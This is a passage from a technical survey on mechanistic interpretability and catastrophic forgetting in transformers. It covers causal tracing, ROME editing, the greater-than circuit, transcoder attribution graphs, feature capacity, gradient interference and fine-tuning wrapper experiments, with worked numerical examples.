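The indirect effect of an activation is the probability of the correct answer in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. GPT-J gave the correct answer, "Seattle", a probability of 92.3% normally and 0.1% in the corrupted run, with the noise. If restoring one activation raised the 0.1% to 40.1%, that activation's indirect effect would be 40 percentage points.

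Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feedforward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence.

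They then restored the stream in an early layer while holding the feedforward outputs at their corrupted values. The early layers lost their effect, whereas higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the feedforward layers in between use the subject's name to look up information about the subject. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) also found the strongest effects at the last subject token in newer models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B.

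Causal tracing shows where a restored activation helps, but not how the information reaches the end of the sentence. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) therefore blocked attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". Their results suggest that recall happens in three steps.

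Early feedforward layers first add information about the subject at its last token. Researchers measured this by converting the vector at that token into a ranking of the vocabulary and checking what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50% in the later layers. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". Switching off ten early feedforward layers reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

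Attention then brings information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last position. Blocking this attention reduced the probability of the answer by 35–45%. In later layers, attention heads use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector, and blocking attention to the subject in those layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. In GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer had the model's eventual answer as its top token for 68.2% of facts, compared with 31.3% for feedforward layers.

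The heads do more than copy an answer that the feedforward layers have already selected. When the subject's vector just before extraction was converted into a vocabulary ranking, the correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the researchers also found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the attribute. This conversion is only an approximation for middle layers, but the blocking experiments do not depend on it.

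A model could therefore lose a fact in several ways. The early feedforward layers could stop adding the attribute, the relation could fail to reach the last position, or the attention heads could stop extracting the attribute. In the last two cases, information about the subject could survive even though the model answers incorrectly.

### Does finding a fact show where to change it?

If a feedforward layer stores a fact, changing that layer should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with an editing method called ROME. They recorded the neuron activations $a_*$ that a subject produces in one layer, then searched for an output $v_*$ that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. They changed the layer's output weights to

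$$\hat W_2 = W_2 + \frac{(v_* - W_2 a_*)\,(C^{-1} a_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} a_*)^\top a_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W_2$ by $a_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes which activations usually occur together and keeps the effect on other inputs small. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers that causal tracing points to. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

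ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer they tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they found the same pattern with other editing methods and other measures of success. Even when they designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing explained only another 3% of the variation. They concluded that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, but not where an edit can best change the answer. An edit in one layer may override information that other layers have added.

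Another explanation is that changing an activation can switch on a dormant pathway, which normally has no effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that ROME edits can work this way. If so, an edit could succeed without changing the pathway that normally recalls the fact.

Guo, Syed and colleagues replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that the problem lies in how researchers locate facts. They identified the layers where an athlete's sport first became readable from the model's activations, and fine-tuned only those layers so that the model gave the wrong sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned the components that causal tracing selected. They then retrained each model on the correct sport for half of the athletes. The models fine-tuned using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the correct answers for the other half, compared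 with only about 20% for the models fine-tuned at the layers where the sport first became readable.

Guo and colleagues found that edits guided by causal tracing were often no better than updating the whole model, as Hase and colleagues would predict, but that the lookup layers were a useful target. The relearning comparison covers only the athletes, because none of the edited models relearned much on a more varied set of facts. After tracing-based edits, a simple classifier could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy, so the models had learned to answer incorrectly while still representing the correct answer.

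Later studies disagree about how well causal tracing predicts editing success. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that again found that the choice of layer predicts success better than tracing does. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better where tracing effects were larger. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other.

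Because of this dispute, researchers studying forgetting can't assume that the layer where training changed an answer is the layer that stored it. Fine-tuning could change other parts of the network so that they suppress a fact, while the layers that retrieve it still work.

### The greater-than circuit

Attention heads and feedforward layers also play different roles when GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A valid completion is a two-digit number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, ran the model on 10,000 such sentences. On average, it assigned valid years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

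The researchers found the circuit by path patching, replacing activations with those from sentences in which the first year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, including many wrong answers. The last four feedforward layers (8 to 11) and one attention head had the largest direct effects on the output. But a feedforward layer at the end of the sentence has no access to the first year, so attention heads must supply it.

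Further patching identified seven such heads in layers 5 to 9. They attend to the last two digits of the first year and copy information about them to the end of the sentence. Feedforward layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of later years, while layer 11 mainly favours the 50 years or so after the first one. Layer 8 affects the output mostly through these three layers. Blocking its direct path to the output reduced performance by 14%, compared with 39% for its path through the later layers.

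When everything outside the circuit received the sentences ending in 01, the probability difference was still 72.7 points, or about 89% of the full model's. When only the circuit received those sentences, the difference fell to −36.6 points, so the model assigned more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

Hanna and colleagues then examined the 3,072 neurons in layer 10. Patching most of them had almost no effect, but no single neuron performed the comparison. This follows from the key-value formula, in which an input can change how strongly a neuron is active but not its pattern of effects on the logits. A neuron that favours years above 30 is useful after 1732 but would also favour many wrong answers after 1760. To move the cut-off, the layer has to combine neurons with different patterns. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of greater-than, and adding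 more made the cut-off sharper.

The circuit also works in other sentences. It recovered 88.9% of the model's performance on a sentence about a range of prices. It recovered only 67.8% on a list of increasing years, but adding another feedforward layer and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

However, GPT-2 small doesn't always use the circuit appropriately. When a sentence gives the year something ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, the circuit makes it favour later years when it should choose an earlier one. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", the model could use the circuit to complete the second year correctly, but it relies on other components and repeats 32. A model can therefore have a working circuit for a task and still fail at it, even without fine-tuning.

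### Superposition and transcoders

Superposition is another reason single neurons make poor units for a circuit. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* that a model with more features than neurons has to spread each feature over several neurons.

Features can share dimensions with little interference if they rarely occur together. For example, only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but three features can use directions 120° apart. A vector of length 1 along one of these directions has a dot product of 1 with its own direction and −0.5 with each of the others. If the next step sets negative numbers to zero, it detects only the feature that is present. If two features occur together, each gives a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. Sharing also means that a change to one neuron can affect several features, including some that never occur in the new training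 data.

Researchers separate features by training a second network on the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point in the model from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder predicts a feedforward layer's output from its input, also using a small number of active features, so researchers can follow the computation through the layer.

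Such tools may not always be necessary. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the model's own keys and values are almost as easy to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues also say that tracing circuits through ordinary neurons can give useful results.

Their own method uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several feedforward layers. The features at layer $\ell$ and the predicted feedforward output are

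$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and the real output, with a penalty for using too many features. Because one feature can write to many layers, the method doesn't need a separate copy of it in each, and the resulting circuits are simpler.

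The imitation is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feedforward layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, which had ten million features. The new model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test texts. They excluded texts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure might be higher on ordinary text.

### A worked attribution graph

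To study a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in and hold the attention patterns fixed. The result produces exactly the same output as the original model on that text. From it they build an attribution graph, which shows how features and words in the prompt contributed to the output. The strength of the connection from $s$ to $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

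where $a_s$ is how active the source feature is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the path between them. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8. The total input to a feature, before the threshold, is the sum of these contributions.

In one example, the 18-layer model read "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model had to build the acronym from the words. The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that favour its first letter in the right position, such as A in the middle. These features activate another that favours "DAG" as a whole, which raises the token's logit. Each group of features also affects the logit directly. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that N has already appeared.

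"National" has little influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues think that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend. The method can show what a head copied but not why the head attended to that token, so its graph of an induction circuit would leave out the matching step that makes the circuit work.

A graph also cannot show what caused the transcoder's errors. It includes an error node for the part of a feedforward output that the transcoder failed to reproduce, and this node can influence later features but has no incoming connections. Complete graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers usually remove about 90% of the nodes. This reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%.

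Even an exact match in output does not prove that the graph shows the model's real mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features and checked whether the effects matched those the graph predicted. They mostly did. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the paper's finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

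Anthropic released tools for making these graphs in May 2025, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers another open library. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the method to trace the features behind linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to a version of Gemma 3 that processes images and text, but human experts still have to work out the final circuit. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group features. It reports useful results on 15 existing graphs, although its grouping ignores where features occur and how they influence one another.

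### Comparing feedforward circuits before and after fine-tuning

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 feedforward neurons. A researcher can see which tokens a head attends to before and after fine-tuning. A feedforward layer has no equally convenient unit to compare. The whole layer serves many tasks, and a single neuron may do only a small part of one task while also contributing to others. Small changes in many neurons could disrupt a computation even if none of them looks important alone.

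Transcoder features are closer to the right size, but finding them requires training another network. A transcoder trained on the original model may reproduce the fine-tuned model poorly. Larger errors could mean the circuit has changed or only that the transcoder no longer fits. Training a new transcoder could reduce the errors, but its features might not correspond to the old ones. Crosscoders are meant to avoid this problem by learning one set of features for both models.

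Causal tracing can compare the models without a transcoder, but it needs the same kind of baseline as a comparison of two circuits, because its results also vary with wording. *Moir* (2026) used 100 facts to compare three models with their instruction-tuned versions. The overall pattern across layers stayed similar, but the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14. Recall may have moved, but *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found the peak for the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 in the same model, depending only on the wording of the sentence. An average over 100 facts should be more stable than a single example.

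*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead traces the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version. In one example, the fine-tuned model wrote "Wait" after proposing an answer of 70. In the graph, this came mainly from new features that favour words for reconsidering an answer, and the 70 itself had little influence. Such a graph can show what fine-tuning added, but it leaves out the base model's internal computation, so it cannot show whether an older circuit still works.

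## Theory of how new training could damage an old circuit

The hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes the components behind an old ability so that they no longer compute what they did, and that this change causes the model to lose the ability. Showing that a circuit changed is therefore not enough to confirm the hypothesis. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) applies the idea to language models and suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on example answers partly because it preserves more of the original circuit.

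### Four accounts of a lost ability

Suppose a fine-tuned model can no longer choose between two names. At least four accounts fit the lower score:

- Circuit damage: the circuit's components no longer do their jobs. For example, the S-inhibition heads no longer pass on the position of the repeated name.
- Circuit disuse: the circuit still works, but nothing triggers it or other components outweigh its output. A wrapper, a small new mechanism that overrides an old ability, is one instance.
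- Readout misalignment: the S-inhibition heads still write the position to the residual stream, but the name movers no longer read it correctly.
- Diffuse drift: small changes across the whole network add up to the loss, and no specific circuit accounts for it.

Researchers can try to tell these possibilities apart by training a new probe on the fine-tuned model's activations, patching the original model's activations into the circuit, retraining the model on the old task, or repeating the fine-tuning with the circuit's weights frozen.

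| Account | New probe | Cross-model patching | Relearning | Freezing the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit damage | Fails to find what the broken step computed | Restores the ability | Slow | Prevents the loss |
| Circuit disuse | Succeeds if the circuit is active but outweighed | Restores the ability if nothing triggered the circuit; does little if other components outweigh it | Fast | Does not prevent the loss |
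| Readout misalignment | Succeeds, though a probe from the original model may fail | Restores the ability if the feature moved; fails if its readers changed | Fast | Prevents the loss if it covers both the writers and the readers of the feature |
| Diffuse drift | Becomes somewhat less accurate in many layers | Brings a small gain per component | Probably fast, because each weight has changed little | Helps little more than freezing other components |

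Several of these accounts make the same predictions. Patching can restore the ability whether the circuit was damaged, a feature moved, or nothing triggered the circuit, because the patch supplies the output that later components use. Fast relearning fits every account except damage, and even a damaged model may relearn quickly if it has a backup. Freezing a circuit fixes its weights but not its inputs, so changes in earlier layers could still disrupt it.

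A new probe helps to separate damage from misalignment. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applies this test to image classifiers trained to forget one class. With four of the forgetting methods, the model appeared from its outputs to have forgotten the class, but a new linear classifier could still recognise the class from the model's internal representation with 70–83% accuracy. However, a probe can also detect information that the model never uses. A researcher could distinguish damage from disuse by giving the fine-tuned heads the inputs they received in the original model and checking whether they still produce the original outputs.

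### Capacity and readout

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) describe forgetting at the level of features. Each feature $i$ has a feature vector $\phi_i$, whose direction and length show how a layer represents it. New training can rotate this vector or change its length. Either change can reduce the feature's allocated capacity, which measures how much of a dimension it has to itself:

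$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes the feature itself, and a feature of length zero has no capacity. According to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier study of this measure, the total capacity of all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

If two features have vectors of length 1 at right angles, their dot product is 0 and each has a capacity of 1. If one vector rotates until they are 60° apart, the dot product rises to 0.5 and each capacity falls to 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Masip and colleagues call this overlap. If the first vector then shrinks to half its length, its feature's capacity falls to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.0625), or 0.5, while the other's rises to 1 / (1 + 0.0625), or about 0.94. They call this shrinking fading. A feature can also lose capacity without changing if the vector of an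 overlapping feature grows longer.

Suppose a feature rotates by 60° but stays at right angles to all the others. Its capacity is still 1, but a later component that reads along the old direction gets only half the signal, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5. This is readout misalignment, and adjusting the component to read along the new direction is enough to recover the full signal.

A linear readout can recover a feature perfectly without that feature being at right angles to all others, as long as the layer's features are linearly independent. In the example with two features 60° apart, suppose the first points along (1, 0) and the second along (0.5, 0.87). A readout vector of (1, −0.58) recovers all of the first feature and none of the second. Masip and colleagues are therefore too strict when they argue that later layers cannot undo a loss of capacity because a perfect readout requires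 right angles. Their argument works better under superposition, where a readout usually can't cancel all the other features at once. Lower capacity is a warning of lost information, but confirming the loss still requires a new probe.

### How gradients change an old feature

To find out when such changes happen, Masip and colleagues analysed a model with one layer of features and a readout. Its prediction is

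$$\hat y = w^\top \sum_i f_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $w$ is the readout vector, which they call a probe. The model learns task A, then task B with a new readout. If training reduces the squared error with learning rate $\eta$, the average change in a feature vector during task B is

$$\Delta \phi_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\,w.$$

Here $\gamma_j = w \cdot \phi_j$ is how strongly the new readout depends on feature $j$, $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the average of $f_i f_j$ (large when two features are active together), and $\beta_i$ is the average of $y f_i$, which measures how well feature $i$ predicts the new answers. The expression in brackets is the average prediction error weighted by the feature's activity. A feature therefore moves when it is active while the model makes errors, and it moves along the new task's readout regardless of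 how this affects task A.

For example, suppose a feature has the vector (1, 0) and a constant activity of 1, and the new readout is (0.6, 0.8). The model predicts 0.6. If the right answer is −1, the error is 1.6, and one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the feature's vector to (0.904, −0.128), which rotates it by about 8° and shortens it by 9%. Task A's old readout, (1, 0), now gives 0.904 instead of 1.

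In the best case, the two tasks use entirely different features. An old feature is then never active during task B, so both terms in the brackets are zero and its vector does not change. The worst case in the analysis is a feature that is active in both tasks but points to opposite answers in each. A feature that is active but irrelevant to the new task is also at risk, because nothing in the training preserves it.

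Weight decay and multiple readouts can make forgetting worse. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, affects even features that task B never activates. If it shortened a vector by 0.01% per step, only 37% of the length would remain after 10,000 steps. Multiple readouts leave less space at right angles to all of them. In a layer with $m$ dimensions, this space has $m - 1$ dimensions for a single readout, but can have as few as $m - p$ for $p$ readouts. Old features that the new task does not need get pushed into this smaller space, where they overlap more.

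Depth adds another risk because a feature in a late layer depends on every layer before it. Masip and colleagues conjecture that such a feature will most likely fade, since a change in any one layer can weaken it, while preserving its direction requires all the layers to stay coordinated.

They also considered tasks that share a readout. When no old answer is correct during task B, training pushes active features away from the old answers' readouts. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, this push nearly disappears once the model gives the old answers a probability close to zero. A language model uses one unembedding matrix for all its tasks, so a shared readout is closer to ordinary fine-tuning than separate readouts are.

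### Experiments with known features

Masip and colleagues tested these predictions on a model that stored 80 features in 20 dimensions. They trained it on five tasks in sequence, each with 100,000 artificial examples in which about 90% of the features were inactive. They varied how many features the tasks shared and whether the shared features predicted the same answers. They averaged the results over five runs.

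The model forgot almost nothing when the tasks shared no features. When the tasks shared all their features, earlier tasks lost an average of 21% of their original accuracy if the features predicted the same answers, 33% if they predicted opposite answers, and 36% if their roles were unrelated. Unrelated roles were therefore slightly more harmful than conflicting ones, although the formal worst case is a conflict.

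New probes showed that much of this loss was misalignment. They recovered nearly all the accuracy in the 21% case, where the feature vectors had grown about 44% longer and the old readouts could not handle the stronger signal. When tasks shared half their features in unrelated roles, accuracy fell 26% with the old readouts and 12% with new probes.

The case with opposite answers fits the framework less well. New probes still lost 16% of the accuracy, even though the features' capacity and length had increased. Masip and colleagues think that training had rearranged the features so that ones the old task needed to tell apart now interfered with each other, which measuring capacity alone would not have shown.

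Adding layers made forgetting worse. In deep versions, old features lost most of their capacity when the tasks used the same features in unrelated roles. Some forgetting occurred even when the tasks shared no features, apparently because the vectors had grown and the old readouts no longer decoded them correctly.

### A Vision Transformer and crosscoders

In a real network, researchers do not know the features in advance. Masip and colleagues looked for them with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several versions of a model at once. It combines the versions' activations for the same input into one list of feature activities $f(x)$, then rebuilds each version's activations separately:

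$$\hat a^{(t)}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)} f(x) + b^{(t)}.$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}$ is the vector for feature $i$ after task $t$. All versions share the same list of features, so researchers can track a feature's direction and length from one task to the next.

The researchers trained a small Vision Transformer, a transformer for images, on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, two classes at a time. It learned to tell dogs from trucks, then cats from cars, and so on through five tasks, each with its own classifier. The model had six layers and 128 dimensions, and the crosscoder had 192 features, of which six could be active at a time. For each task, the researchers followed the five features that best predicted the answers and that the classifier relied on most.

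Accuracy on each task fell as the model learned new ones. In the last layer, the vectors of the important features grew shorter but did not overlap much more than before. These features also stayed active in later tasks while their relation to the answers changed, as in the theory's harmful cases. Many seemed to represent backgrounds such as grass or asphalt. The researchers had switched off weight decay, so it cannot explain why the vectors shrank.

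To test for misalignment, they built new classifiers from the features' current vectors, weighted by each feature's original importance. This recovered the accuracy only for the dogs and trucks task, which resembles the next task, and they concluded that fading was the main cause of the loss. The evidence for this is limited because fading reduces capacity only when features overlap, and a classifier with fixed weights could miss information that a newly trained probe would find. In a related test, *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) trained new probes after the model had learned two CIFAR-10 tasks and recovered much of the old task's accuracy, though not all of it for most training methods.

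The vectors shrank less and overlap increased more when all tasks shared one classifier than when they had separate classifiers. With separate classifiers, features in earlier layers gained capacity, whereas previous studies had found that those layers stayed stable. Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary and warn that crosscoder features are approximate and can vary from one training run to another.

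The theory assumes that features are known directions, that training changes them directly, and that the readout is linear. It does not include attention heads or a chain of components, so it describes only how one link in a circuit could fail. The practical test used a small image model and did not examine whether a known circuit in a language model fails this way.

### A case in which attention loses its mechanism

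Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, analysed attention directly. They studied one attention layer without the softmax, pretrained to predict a number $y$ from an input $x$ after seeing examples of the same task. The pretrained layer uses its query-key matrix $Q$ to compare the new input with the examples. They then fine-tuned it on a single task, $y = \theta_0 \cdot x$ plus noise, with no examples in the prompt. In that setting, its prediction reduces to

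$$\hat y = (v \cdot x)\,(q + x^\top Q x),$$

where $v$ belongs to the value matrix and $q$ is a single number. To predict $\theta_0 \cdot x$ for every input, the second factor has to be constant. The best solution therefore sets $Q$ to zero and stores the task in $v$, which removes the mechanism for learning from examples.

With five input dimensions, a noise variance of 0.1 and a signal variance of 1, their formulas give the pretrained model a squared error of 0.1 with very many examples and 1.1 with none. After full fine-tuning, the error is 1.1 with very many examples and 0.1 with none. If only the value matrix changes and $Q$ stays frozen, the error is 0.11 with many examples and about 0.32 with none, so the model keeps the old mechanism but learns the new task less well.

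This is circuit damage in a strict sense, because the new task is easiest to solve without the old mechanism. Real transformers have softmax attention and many layers, so they could keep the mechanism elsewhere. But Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on humanities questions with no examples in the prompt. Full fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on prompts with seven examples, while training only the value matrices preserved it.

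### Gradient interference

All these changes begin with gradients, and a more general theory asks only whether the old and new tasks pull the weights in the same direction. For a small step on the new task, the change in the old task's loss is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

If the gradients of the old and new losses have a negative dot product, a small training step on the new task increases the old loss. Suppose a model has two weights, the old gradient is (1, 2), the new one is (−3, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. The dot product is −1, so the old loss rises by about 0.1. The change in the first weight adds 0.3, and the change in the second subtracts 0.2. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) points out that training on a new task can harm or improve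 an old one only if the two tasks share weights.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this on five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*. They trained each model on questions it had answered incorrectly and counted how many previously correct answers it lost. They then took the old questions whose gradients opposed those of the new questions, and compared the most strongly opposed third with the most weakly opposed third. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B forgot 36% of the strongly opposed questions and 0.9% of the weakly opposed ones. Most other combinations of model and test showed a similar gap, but on medical questions Llama 3.2 3B forgot 12.6% of the strongly opposed questions and 11.1% of the weakly opposed ones.

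They also found that the two gradients usually had opposite signs in 50–75% of the weights. Two unrelated gradients would disagree on about half of the weights by chance, so this is weak evidence that interference affects the whole network and not a small circuit. The size of the disagreement is more informative. In Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU, the opposing weights contributed −1,851 to the dot product and the others +692. When the researchers froze the opposing weights, forgetting was negligible, although they needed the old questions to identify those weights.

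The dot product can't explain all forgetting. If a model has learned the old task fully, its old gradient is close to zero, and so is the dot product. The loss then depends on curvature, or how sharply it rises as the weights move away from their current values:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the total change in the weights and $H$ describes the curvature. A change of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in a direction with a curvature of 100, but by only 0.0005 in one with a curvature of 0.1.

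Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured this in networks trained mostly on images. Nearly 10% of the new task's update lay along the most sharply curved 0.06% of directions. Random changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting. The effect persisted even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the two tasks' data cannot be the whole explanation.

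They attribute this to training on the old task, which leaves weight matrices in which a few directions dominate. The new gradients pass through the same matrices, which steer them toward the directions the old task depends on. In their analysis of linear networks, the effect appears with at least two layers and grows with depth. This is evidence against the simplest form of diffuse drift, in which the amount of random change alone causes the loss. Small changes throughout a network could still cause it if they line up with directions to which the old task is sensitive.

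The amount of change is also an imperfect guide to forgetting in language models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a series of tasks. The size of the updates had a rank correlation of 0.48 with forgetting, compared with 0.59 for a measure of how poorly the directions of the tasks' updates matched those of the model's accumulated changes. Query and key matrices made up about 86% of the matrices with the most strongly opposed gradients, while feedforward and value matrices made up about 89% of those with the greatest mismatch in direction. Researchers who measured opposed gradients would therefore look for damage in where heads attend, while those who measured mismatch in direction would look at what heads and feedforward layers output.

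### When forgetting reverses itself

Interference can also hide knowledge without erasing it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with each group's answers drawn from a separate list. They then trained it only on facts about new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, then partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

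They explain this with a small associative memory. Each fact has a key

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the common part. At first, every new fact requires a shift toward B's list. Training writes this shift into the common part, so the internal representations of all the old facts move in the same direction, at a speed proportional to $\alpha$. The representations of A's facts keep their positions relative to one another, but a bias toward the wrong list outweighs them.

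The recovery depends on normalisation, a rescaling step that keeps the representation at a fixed length, so a large common shift leaves less of that length for the parts specific to each fact. The model needs those parts once it has learned the new facts individually, so training reduces the shift again. Smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the later decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the logits of A's facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

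This may still fit the prediction that tasks with nothing in common are safe. The new answers did not overlap with A's, but the questions had the same form, so the old and new facts shared features that now had to lead to different answers, which is close to Masip and colleagues' worst case.

The collapse also occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Recall of old facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned details, but not when the new facts matched real products to manufacturers. The kind of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the common shift probably remained useful. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

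The collapse is an example of circuit disuse, because a bias toward new answers overrides facts that the model still stores. The slow decline reflects lasting changes to individual facts. Both occurred in the same training run, so a test early in fine-tuning could support a different explanation than a test at the end.

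## Controlled experiments in small models

Researchers may be wrong about how a mechanism in a large language model worked before fine-tuning. Small models reduce this risk because researchers can write a mechanism directly into the weights, train a model on a task simple enough to follow, or start from a circuit that others have described in detail.

### A model that counts letters

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, fine-tuned two kinds of small transformer. They built the first with Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. Their program counted the a's in a string of letters, so they knew what the model computed before they fine-tuned it. They used ordinary training for the second kind, which had about three million parameters and learned from strings generated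 by a formal grammar, a set of rules for producing sequences. It learned five tasks, such as counting a letter or finding its sixth occurrence. Markers at the start of each string specified the task and the letter.

They then fine-tuned both models to count b's. In some of the new data, every string contained exactly one more b than a. On a string with five a's and six b's, a model can get the right answer, 6, either by counting the b's or by counting the a's and adding one. The two methods give different answers only on strings that break the pattern. Given three a's and six b's, a model that counts the a's and adds one answers 4 instead of 6.

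Both models learned the shortcut. After fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.01, the compiled model answered correctly on 98.3% of strings with the pattern and 0.2% of strings without it. When the grammar-trained model had hardly ever counted b's in pretraining, its scores on the same two groups were 100% and 0%. Its accuracy at counting a's on strings without the pattern fell from 100% to 17.5%. This drop made it look as if the model had forgotten how to count a's, but all of its new answers depended on that count.

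Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. Here the wrapper is tiny because the model only has to learn to add one.

### Signs that the old count survived

If a wrapper hides the old ability, removing the wrapper should bring the ability back. To find the right weights to remove, the researchers estimated how the loss on the old task would change if they set a weight $w_i$ to zero:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\,w_i\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{old}}}{\partial w_i}.$$

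A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 4 gives −2, so removing it should help the old task. In the grammar-trained model, removing the 5–15 neurons with the largest estimated benefit restored the counting of a's after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, while accuracy on b's fell. In the compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60 points.

This procedure selects weights because they lower performance on the old task, so some improvement is expected. But deleting one weight can't create the ability to count, so most of the mechanism must still have been there. The researchers also checked that the model gave a range of answers afterwards, so the improvement didn't come from repeating one common number.

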